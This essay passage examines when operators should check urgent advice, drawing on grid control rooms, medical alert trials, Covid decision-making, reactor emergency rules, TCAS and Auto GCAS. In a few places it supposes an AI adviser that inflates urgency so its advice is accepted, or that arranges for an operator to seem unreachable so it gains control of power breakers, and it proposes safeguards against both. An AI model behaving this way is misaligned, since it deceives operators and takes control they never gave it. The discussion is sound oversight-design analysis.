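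| L | Loss from acting on wrong advice | 1,000 |
| h | Harm from each minute of waiting | 2 or 10 |
| t | Minutes the check takes | 5 |
| r | Chance that the operator rejects sound advice | 0.1 |
| M | Loss from rejecting sound advice | 100 |

Checking is better on average than following the advice at once if

p × c × L > h × t + (1 − p) × r × M

The left side is the loss the operator avoids by catching wrong advice, which is 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30. The right side is the harm done by waiting plus the loss from rejecting sound advice, and that loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5. If each minute of waiting does 2 units of harm, the right side is 19.5 and the check is worthwhile. If each minute does 10, the right side is 59.5, about twice the benefit of checking, and the operator should follow the advice immediately. The two sides are equal when each minute does 4.1 units of harm.

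If the advice is wrong only 1% of the time, checking it prevents a loss of 6 but causes a loss of 9.9 by rejecting sound advice, so the check would do more harm than good even if it took no time.

#### Why a quick check may not help

Shortening the check reduces the harm from waiting, but the operator also catches a smaller share of the wrong advice. In one minute, Reyes can look at the flow on line 12 and little else, while five minutes is enough to rerun the simulation and call a neighbouring control room. People in a hurry also rely more on the machine, which is one reason the FDA regulates software for urgent medical decisions. The next table assumes that the operator catches more errors as the check gets longer, with the other values unchanged.

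| Length of check | Wrong advice caught | Loss prevented | Cost if waiting costs 2 a minute | Cost if waiting costs 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 10 | 11.5 | 19.5 |
| 2 minutes | 35% | 17.5 | 13.5 | 29.5 |
| 5 minutes | 60% | 30 | 19.5 | 59.5 |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 37.5 | 29.5 | 109.5 |

When each minute of waiting causes a loss of 2, a five-minute check is the best of these options, and a one-minute check is worse than none. When the loss is 10 a minute, none of the listed checks is worthwhile. A utility that responds to urgency by telling operators to check faster may therefore delay action without gaining much protection.

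#### What the formula leaves out

The operator and the adviser may make the same mistake. Suppose half of the system's wrong recommendations come from an error in the grid model, and the operator's simulation uses that model too. Rerunning the simulation will not reveal those mistakes. If the operator still catches 60% of the others, the share caught overall falls to 30% and the benefit of checking falls to 15. Five minutes of checking is then no longer worthwhile, even when waiting costs only 2 a minute. Quickly checking an independent meter could be more useful than running a long study on the same software.

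The operator may also have to rely on the adviser to know how urgent the decision is. If each minute of delay does 2 units of harm but the system reports 10, an operator who applies the formula correctly will skip a worthwhile check. A system could learn to exaggerate urgency without any plan to deceive, if its training rewarded recommendations that people accepted and people scrutinised urgent ones less. Urgency estimates should therefore come from measured flows, the line's known heat limits or a fixed rule such as MISO's 30 minutes.

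The harm from waiting is rarely constant either. An overloaded line may do no damage for 20 minutes and then cause a regional blackout. The operator can sometimes reduce that danger before the check is finished. Reyes cut off half the district and asked the Riverside power station for more output, which left time to check whether the other half had to be cut off too.

### An alert that was hard to override

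An organisation can require people to stop and check instead of hoping that they will. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole increases the risk of serious bleeding, and software can warn doctors who prescribe them together. Clinicians ignore many such warnings, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), the US government website PSNet's summary of a trial by Strom and colleagues. Strom's team tested an alert that nearly blocked the second prescription. Doctors who still wanted both drugs had to check with a pharmacist.

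The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to the new alert or to standard practice, starting in August 2006. They counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the new alert and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with standard practice.

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reported that the university's review board stopped the trial after six months. In the group with the new alert, two patients had gone without the antibiotic they needed and two without warfarin. None came to harm, although some waited up to three days, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive*.

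At the comparison group's rate, 194 alerts would have led to about 26 desired responses. The new alert produced about 85 more, so the four known delays amount to one for every 21 extra desired responses. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, but the trial's main result counted prescriptions. Like the number that Penda's managers used for coaching, it measured compliance, so a doctor who correctly insisted on both drugs for a particular patient would have counted against the alert.

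*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing with alerts, and it mentions the four delays as an exception. Near-blocking is risky because stopping can be unsafe. For example, a patient with an infection or a blood clot may be in more danger without the drug. A control room would run the same risk if its software kept the operator from cutting power until they had answered the AI system's objection.

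### Alerts that emergency call-takers ignored

An alert that doesn't block anything is easy to dismiss, so it may not change what people do. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested such an alert at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. The dispatchers there are nurses and paramedics who answer the calls, and when they recognise a cardiac arrest, they send help and tell the caller how to do chest compressions. Between September 2018 and December 2019, a machine-learning model listened to calls and updated its estimate of the chance of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

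The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves. Even so, recognition took 1.72 minutes on average with the alert and 1.70 without it.

The dispatchers had some reason to keep listening to the caller, because about 82% of the alerts shown to them were false. The tool also did not explain how it reached its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, so a dispatcher could check an alert only by asking the caller more questions.

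Yet judging by the trial's figures, acting on every alert would probably have been better. Across both groups, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra arrest. Urgent ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7%. Even if dispatchers could have judged the alerts instantly, their judgement would have been worth using only if missing a cardiac arrest was less than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary response. Most people would consider it far worse than that, since the caller gets no instructions for chest compressions. But an ambulance sent to a false alarm may be unavailable to someone else, and this would affect a small service more than Copenhagen's.

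Advice that is usually wrong can still be worth following at once if a wrong action does little harm and is easy to reverse. A dispatcher can send an ambulance, keep questioning the caller, and call the ambulance back if it isn't needed. Cutting off power to 40,000 households does much more harm, so a grid adviser that was wrong four times in five would need much more checking.

The trial had several weaknesses. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The same dispatchers took calls with and without alerts, and may have learned from the alerts to listen for signs they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also thought they should have trained the dispatchers more.

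*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a later review, reports that emergency dispatch services around the world have since introduced AI-assisted systems, though dispatchers working in the traditional way still miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call. The Copenhagen model was much simpler than the language models of 2026, so its false-alarm rate is a poor guide to what a new system could do. The Copenhagen dispatchers' behaviour is probably more relevant today. Like the clinical officers in Kenya, they changed their behaviour little in response to advice they were free to ignore.

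### When ministers waited

Sometimes the adviser is quick and the person in charge takes weeks to decide. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers got much of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which had no power to impose restrictions. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, described the arrangement as "science advisers advise and ministers decide". In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), Heather Hallett, the former judge who leads the public inquiry into the pandemic, quotes an estimate that agreeing on a joint scientific view delayed advice by "at most two calendar days".

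If infections double every seven days, daily new infections rise by about 22% during a two-day delay. Hallett considered the delay worthwhile because ministers got one view that several disciplines had tested, instead of a choice between competing experts. Decisions in the autumn of 2020 took much longer, as the dates in *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* show.

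| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 September | SAGE lists a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown among its options and warns that infections may be doubling every 7 days |
| 5 October | The Welsh Government receives advice that it needs further restrictions |
| 16 October | Northern Ireland begins a four-week circuit breaker, after advice that it needed six weeks |
| 23 October | Wales begins a two-week lockdown |
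| 5 November | England begins its second national lockdown |

England's lockdown began 45 days after the SAGE meeting, and the Welsh one began 18 days after the advice of 5 October. Daily infections would have grown almost sixfold in 18 days at the fastest rate SAGE thought possible. Existing restrictions slowed the actual growth, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry still concluded that an earlier circuit breaker could have shortened England's November lockdown or possibly avoided it.

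Ministers had reasons to hesitate. A lockdown closes businesses and isolates people, and SAGE did not advise on the economy. On 20 September the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, also met scientists who disagreed with the official advice, which was a reasonable way to test it. The Treasury's opposing advice was weaker. According to Hallett, a briefing for the Chancellor called the economic effects of a circuit breaker "catastrophic" but did not analyse the effects of going without one. Ministers therefore had no comparable warning about the economic effects of waiting.

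Johnson may also have found it hard to grasp the harm that delay would do. In July 2020, Vallance wrote in his private diary that the Prime Minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". An adviser's diary, written at the end of a hard day, is one-sided evidence, but a minister who doesn't understand doubling will underestimate the harm from another week of discussion. A grid adviser could show an operator the effect of delay more plainly, by displaying how many more households would lose power if the decision came five minutes later.

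Hallett's Inquiry accepts that ministers may reject scientific advice, as long as they clearly understand their reasons and the consequences, in a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The Inquiry found that Johnson had repeatedly changed his mind in September and October. An operator who keeps switching between "cut" and "wait" likewise uses up the time without rejecting the advice or acting on it.

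#### Who was responsible in March

The causes of the delay in March 2020 are harder to separate. The government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, citing modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's adviser, rejects the Inquiry's account. In a statement reported by the BBC, he argued that at the start of 2020 the experts "advised us to do almost nothing".

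Hallett's own evidence partly supports this objection. John Edmunds, one of the government's disease modellers, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not said clearly what they wanted to achieve or what they would rule out, so the scientists guessed, and both they and the ministers contributed to the delay.

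An AI adviser could learn to guess in the same way. If operators have rejected every large power cut it recommended, a system trained on their decisions may stop recommending them, even when nothing smaller will work. The utility should tell the system which actions the law or safety rules forbid, and have it show the others even if operators usually reject them.

Ministers also used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured their accountability for the decisions and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists received. The written record also had gaps. Public Health Wales has no full record of the advice it gave early in the pandemic, and the Welsh Government did not start requesting advice more systematically, with formal advice notes in reply, until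 12 October 2020.

In its response, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged failures to act quickly and to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. Its revised crisis handbook recommends two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and officials have drafted plans that set out roles and decision-making structures for each catastrophic risk. This should save time working out who is in charge. A future prime minister could still hesitate for six weeks, because knowing who decides doesn't determine how bad things must get before that person acts.

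### Deciding before the emergency

A *standing order* settles part of that question in advance by authorising a stated action under stated conditions. In the control room, a standing order might read: "If the control software finds that losing any one line would load another above 110% of its limit, and no power station can correct this within ten minutes, the shift operator may cut off District 4 without calling a manager."

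Managers can argue about the 110% in the spring, so the operator later only has to check whether the conditions hold. Copenhagen's dispatchers had similar instructions during the trial. Once they chose to act on an alert, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately, without first working out which response the case called for.

A standing order can accidentally give the AI system power to act by requiring the operator to cut off the district whenever the system recommends it. The conditions for a cutoff should therefore depend on measurements or on separate control software. The system can point out that the conditions seem to hold, but its opinion should not be one of them. The order should also say that the operator "may" cut off the district, so that the operator is free to wait if something looks wrong.

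Orders go out of date, as stored switching plans do, and the people who write them cannot foresee everything. Two faults may occur together that nobody considered in combination. Each order should have an expiry date, and someone should review it after every use.

Suppose preparation cuts the check from five minutes to two without reducing the share of errors the operator catches. If waiting costs 10 a minute, the total cost in the formula falls from 59.5 to 29.5. That is just below the benefit of 30, so the check becomes barely worthwhile.

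#### Simple automatic protection

When even two minutes is too long, a simple device can put equipment into a safe state without anyone's judgement. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows this at new American reactors that adjust their output to follow demand on the grid. An automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator must always be able to reject a demand immediately if meeting it could threaten safety.

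A protection system with fixed limits has no discretion because it only compares a measurement with a number that engineers chose. They can test it beforehand across its whole range. An AI system that weighed the circumstances before refusing would hold a veto and be much harder to predict.

Automatic shutoff devices work best where stopping is safe, as with NuScale's reactors, which can stay safe on their own for days. A power grid has no state that is safe for everyone. Disconnecting a district protects the other lines but may cut power to someone who depends on a breathing machine at home. Utilities should therefore keep automatic cuts small, reserve them for failures that spread faster than people can react, and leave larger cuts to the operator.

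#### Rehearsal and a deputy

Rehearsals make people faster, and simulator exercises that include faulty recommendations also provide the numbers needed for the formula. Without such exercises, a utility can only guess whether a five-minute check is worthwhile. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett found that all four UK governments had similarly failed to prepare adequately for the challenges and risks of imposing a lockdown.

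Preparation also fails if it depends on one person being present. Ian Young, the chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Hallett found that Northern Ireland's own scientific advice had to wait for his return. Young set up its advisory group on 27 April, more than a month after the lockdown began. The region's chief medical officer told the Inquiry that small jurisdictions may have too many such single points of failure.

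Young was an adviser, but an absent decision-maker can cause a longer delay, because nobody else may be allowed to act. Every shift in the control room therefore needs a named deputy who can order or refuse a power cut. If the deputy must first try to reach the shift manager, the 30 minutes could run out before the manager answers. The log should record when authority passes between them, so that neither assumes the other is deciding.

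### Breaking a reactor's rules to keep it safe

Standing orders cover only the emergencies that someone has imagined. American reactor law also lets staff break a plant's operating limits in an unforeseen emergency if following them would be dangerous. Those limits are in the technical specifications, which are part of the plant's licence and state, for example, which safety equipment must be working while the reactor runs. The emergency rule, in paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, dates from 1983.

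Paragraph (x) permits a departure from the licence under these conditions:

1. There is an emergency.
2. The action is reasonable.
3. The plant needs to take it immediately to protect public health and safety.
4. No action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

The last condition protects operators from hindsight. An investigator with six months to study the event may find a lawful action that would have worked, but the operator only had to consider the options apparent at the time. Without this condition, a cautious operator might keep searching the manual for a permitted remedy until it was too late. The other conditions keep the exception narrow, so it doesn't cover saving the company money or a danger that leaves time to ask the regulator.

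The regulator has a different procedure for less urgent cases. If a plant unexpectedly breaches a technical specification, and obeying the rules would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety, the plant can ask the NRC to suspend enforcement of the requirement temporarily, as the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains. When there is no time to ask, the plant can act first and report afterwards. Pilots and airline dispatchers have similar emergency powers.

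#### Who may approve a departure

Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can approve the departure, so the crew doesn't have to find the plant manager at night. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explains that if more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement.

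Some people in the industry had doubted this, because a security-planning template that the NRC approved in 2004 had the most senior official get a senior operator's approval first. The NRC replied that plants may require both people to agree but don't have to. A manager without a licence who can decide alone may overrule the person who knows the controls best, but requiring two people to agree can produce a stalemate. The word "available" is also vague, so a crew could waste minutes looking for someone senior. A utility that adopted the idea could let the shift operator decide unless a manager had already taken over and the log showed when.

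The NRC's new framework for advanced reactors has a matching rule, which explicitly requires approval before the action. It also adds a category of approver, the "generally licensed reactor operator", for plants designed to depend less on human intervention. For reactors that have shut down permanently and removed their fuel, a certified fuel handler may also approve. In every case, the emergency relaxes the limits on what a qualified person may do, but that person must still decide before anyone acts.

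A utility with an AI adviser could write its own emergency rule. It might let the shift operator skip a step in the switching procedure, exceed a line's normal rating for a few minutes, or cut power to a district that no standing order covers, as long as the operator submits a written account by the next day. The AI system could suggest any of these departures and draft the account. The rule should not allow the operator to connect the system to the breakers, however short-handed the control room is, because nobody would have tested the connection and the staff might leave it in place after the emergency.

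## Aviation: binding advice, emergency authority and automatic rescue

An aircraft captain in an emergency has more freedom than a reactor crew, because the captain can depart from the rules without anyone else's approval. Aviation also gives some advisers far more power than a reactor's engineer or a commander's lawyer has. An airline dispatcher on the ground may act alone if the captain can't be reached, pilots must obey an automatic collision warning, and some fighter jets automatically take over from a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

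### The captain's emergency authority

Under the American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the captain is directly responsible for the aircraft and is "the final authority" on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break any of the general flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may then ask for a written report. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a captain who departs from an air traffic controller's clearance must also tell the controller as soon as possible and get a new clearance.

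Airline captains have similar powers under eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, but they must report any departure from the rules within ten days of returning to their home base, even if no one asks. Compulsory reporting would suit a control room better than reporting on request, because a regulator can't ask about a breach it doesn't know about.

### When a dispatcher may act alone

An American airline dispatcher plans flights and follows their progress from the ground. Before departure, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for releasing the flight, and the dispatcher can cancel it if he or she judges it unsafe. Once the plane is in the air, the captain is in command.

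If the dispatcher then learns of an emergency that needs an immediate decision, section 121.557 prescribes these steps:

1. Tell the captain about the emergency.
2. Find out what the captain has decided.
3. Have the decision recorded.
4. If it is impossible to communicate with the captain, declare an emergency and take any action the dispatcher considers necessary.

A dispatcher who uses the fourth step must keep air traffic control informed and send a written report within ten days. Section 121.559 gives the same duties to managers who follow charter flights.

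In a letter about this rule, the FAA (2010) confirmed that a dispatcher may not declare an emergency against the captain's judgement. The dispatcher may act alone only when they cannot reach the captain or lose contact. Even then they cannot fly the aircraft, so in practice the power mostly covers steps on the ground, such as asking controllers to clear other traffic out of the way.

The dispatcher's opinion still limits what the captain may do while the two are in contact. Under the US regulation *14 CFR 121.627*, a captain may not continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot finish safely, unless the captain sees no safer procedure. The captain can reject the dispatcher's warning on that ground, but continuing then counts as an emergency.

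Dispatchers also work for an airline that wants its flights to arrive on time. According to the FAA's *AC 120 101 CHG 1*, American accident investigators have asked that airlines stop suggesting that crews continue a flight to keep to schedule. An AI adviser could have the same bias if its owner rewarded it for avoiding disruption.

#### Could an AI bring the condition about?

The dispatcher's rule is a good model for passing authority to an adviser because the condition is narrow and other people can check it. They can use radio and telephone records to find out whether the dispatcher called and whether anyone answered. If dispatchers could act whenever the captain's judgement seemed poor, they would decide for themselves when to take over.

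But a human dispatcher has little to gain from cutting off a captain, and colleagues would probably notice. An AI system that gained control of the breakers whenever the operator was unreachable might have more opportunity. If it handled the calls itself, it could ring the wrong extension or hang up after two seconds, without breaking any equipment. It could also hold back a warning until the operator left the room, or send it among many other alarms and treat the lack of an answer as absence.

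The first safeguard is to give the AI system no control over the telephones or the test of whether an operator is reachable. Separate software should place the calls, and a warning should go out as soon as measured flows pass a limit, so that the AI system cannot choose when to send it. An operator who is at the console but hasn't answered should count as reachable, because someone who is still thinking has not given up the decision.

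Having several ways to reach people also helps, but only if they are independent. Suppose the control-room phone, the operator's radio and the deputy's mobile phone each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million. But if all three depend on one network switch that fails 1 time in 1,000, they fail together at least that often, and a system with access to the switch could cut off all three at once.

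Finally, authority could pass to another person instead of the adviser. If nobody in the control room answers, the software could send the recommendation to a named person at the regional coordinator, who would then have the power to order the cut. This is possible on a power grid because it has other control rooms, whereas an airline has no second captain on the ground who can take over the aircraft.

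### A warning that pilots must obey

Pilots must follow the advice of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), even while they are at the controls. Airliners carry it as a last defence in case controllers and pilots have both missed a danger. It needs no equipment on the ground. According to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, direction and height, and how soon that aircraft will be closest to its own.

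Suppose two airliners at the same cruising height are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, so they will meet in 50 seconds. When 48 seconds remain, both crews hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, when the aircraft are 7 nautical miles apart, each crew gets a *resolution advisory*, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "climb, climb". Closer to the ground, this advisory comes later, with as little as 15 seconds left. Aircraft that converge slowly could get very close before reaching these time thresholds, so the system also uses fixed distances, such as 1.1 nautical miles at most cruising heights.

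The two aircraft also coordinate. Normally one system identifies the threat slightly before the other, picks the direction that disturbs its own flight least, and transmits its choice. The second system then picks the opposite direction. If both choose at the same time and the choices clash, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, which normally means climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. If 30 seconds remain after that delay, an aircraft accelerating as gently as the designers assume climbs or descends about 700 feet. If one crew climbs and the other descends, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart. The gap falls to about 700 feet if one crew stays level, and to zero if the crew who should climb instead descends at the same rate as the other aircraft.

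Collision-avoidance advice is binding mainly because a pilot who rejects it also disrupts the plan that the other crew is following, whereas a grid operator who rejects a recommendation may simply have a better plan. *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, notes that ignoring an advisory limits the choices left to the other aircraft's system. The other aircraft is then less well protected than if the first had carried no such system.

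### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board was approaching a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace managed by Swiss controllers in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

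One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The visual alert that would have shown the danger about two and a half minutes before the collision was off for maintenance. The main telephone system was also off and its backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw an alert with more than two minutes left could not reach Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller was moving between two screens to handle a late arrival at another airport.

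| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev, which has just begun to descend, and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
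| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS announces "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev; the copilot again points out the instruction |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The danger came from having two sources of advice and no settled rule about which one prevailed, since either alone would probably have saved both aircraft. The BFU concluded that the controller's order came too late to keep the required distance, but would still have prevented a collision if TCAS had not sent the Boeing down as well. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart.

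The system could have reversed its instructions when the Tupolev went the wrong way, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This limit was meant to prevent repeated reversals. The aircraft were descending together, and the conditions for a reversal never arose.

#### What the rules allowed

The rules were unclear about whether the Tupolev's crew had to follow the advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, described the system as an aid to pilots. Its procedures left captains free to use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's operating manual banned manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. A table in the same manual listed the response to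 "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's operator based its training on clear American guidance, and its pilots practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had studied the system and tried it out in a parked aircraft, but their company had no suitable simulator. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned.

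There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

The BFU objected to the word "recommendation", which German law also used. It accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that in those seconds a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In October 2002 it asked ICAO to require pilots to follow the advisory whatever the controller said, unless doing so was too dangerous.

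The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. ACAS is the international name for such systems. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* still makes the captain responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) also still defines the system as one that provides "advice" and the advisory as "recommending" a manoeuvre.

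American guidance is not legally binding and leaves crews slightly more discretion. A crew may disregard an advisory if it has definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it, but the FAA warns that the aircraft in sight may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching terrain take precedence over TCAS. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not give contrary instructions.

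TCAS takes priority over the controller because it has more current information about height and exchanges messages with the other aircraft's system. Controllers also may not know that an advisory exists. BFU recommended sending advisories to their screens automatically, but in 2024 the FAA still told pilots that controllers learn of an advisory only if the crew reports it.

A utility that buys an AI adviser should likewise decide beforehand whether to follow the adviser or the regional coordinator when the two disagree. It need not choose the adviser. If the coordinator orders Ana Reyes to keep District 4 connected because a neighbouring region depends on the same lines, the adviser may not know about that dependence.

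Binding advice is tolerable in a cockpit because the system can choose only how an aircraft climbs or descends, and only for less than a minute. If Reyes had to follow the AI system's advice in the same way, the system would be choosing which homes lost power.

### A successor that calculates in advance

A newer system, ACAS Xa, gives pilots almost the same instructions but chooses them differently. TCAS projects each aircraft's path forward and compares the result with fixed limits. ACAS Xa allows for errors in its measurements and for uncertainty about what the other pilot will do. Its designers calculated a penalty score for each possible advisory in a vast number of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the computer combines those scores with further calculations.

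A simplified example with invented penalties shows how uncertainty about the other aircraft's position affects the advice. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an advisory that moves the aircraft away from the other one, 100 for an advisory that moves it towards the other one, and 40 for waiting for another measurement. If there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft is above, advising a descent has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7. That is lower than the penalty for waiting, so the system advises a descent. If the other aircraft is equally likely to be above or below, advising either direction has an expected penalty of 50.5, so waiting is better.

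The FAA expects ACAS Xa to issue fewer advisories than TCAS while providing equivalent protection against collisions. Another version, ACAS Xo, lets pilots suppress advisories about one aircraft the crew has already seen, for example during an approach to closely spaced parallel runways. If a second aircraft becomes a threat meanwhile, the suppression ends. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), only the latest version of TCAS and these two newer systems meet Europe's requirement for airliners.

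ACAS Xa is more sophisticated than a limit switch, but engineers can test its lookup table against millions of simulated encounters before anyone flies with it. They cannot test a language model this way if it may phrase its advice in any words and respond to any situation.

### How often pilots comply

Making advice binding does not ensure that people follow it. OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people who run international flights, reported on a study by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. The study found that over 12 months in central Europe, crews flew only 38% of advisories correctly, and 34% of aircraft manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

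Those figures are second-hand, and "correctly" may be a strict standard that excludes a crew who climbed slightly too slowly. The share who went the wrong way is harder to explain that way. If both aircraft in an encounter received advisories and their crews behaved independently, both crews would follow them correctly only about 14% of the time.

Crews complied about twice as often as the Kenyan clinical officers, who had no duty to follow their alerts. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a legal duty is not enough without practice. The FAA says crews may hesitate because of the controller's clearance or because they fear later scrutiny.

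Unclear wording also causes mistakes. An earlier version of TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots needed to climb or descend more slowly. Some climbed or descended faster instead and lost separation from other aircraft. The current version announces "level off, level off", which names the action. A grid adviser that recommended "adjust District 4" could cause the same kind of error.

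Some manufacturers let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre itself, while the pilots watch and disconnect it if it responds wrongly. This removes the delay while a startled pilot reacts, but the system then acts instead of advising, and the crew can only stop it.

### Rescue without asking the pilot

Fighter aircraft provide the best evidence that advice alone is sometimes not enough. Pilots can fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost track of which way is up, or have fainted when a tight turn drained blood from the brain. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

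A spoken warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may disbelieve it or pull in the wrong direction. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore recovers the aircraft itself. According to Aerospace Testing International, it compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and prompts the pilot when a crash is imminent. If the pilot does not respond, it steers the aircraft away from danger and then returns control to the pilot.

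#### Waiting until the last moment

Warnings also have to come early enough for even an alert pilot to react. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose, so an early warning will often be unnecessary, and pilots may learn to ignore it. An automatic system can wait longer because it doesn't need time to notice, understand and decide.

In a simplified calculation, an aircraft flying at speed v in a dive of angle θ loses about v²(1 − cos θ) / (g(n − 1)) of height while pulling out, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the force of the pull in multiples of the aircraft's weight. At 250 metres a second, in a 30-degree dive and with a pull of 5, it loses about 213 metres. Before the pull-out it is descending at 125 metres a second, so from 1,000 metres above flat ground it has a little over six seconds before it must start to pull out.

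If a pilot takes two seconds to react, a warning has to come 250 metres higher than the automatic recovery. Every deliberate dive that the pilot pulls out of between those two heights would set off a needless warning but no automatic recovery. The real system must also allow for hills, turns and errors in its map.

In its first rescue, in 2014, Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a steep attack run "at the very last possible second", according to an official quoted by Air Force Magazine. It has also saved pilots who could not have responded to a warning. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit reports on a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system flew the aircraft clear.

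Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override Auto GCAS. The system can therefore rescue an unconscious pilot without taking authority away from a conscious one. It also avoids the problem with the dispatcher's rule, because it does not have to establish that the pilot is absent or unfit, which would be difficult and open to error. It only has to detect that almost no time remains to avoid the ground and that nobody has cancelled the recovery.

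#### Lives saved, and what made the system testable

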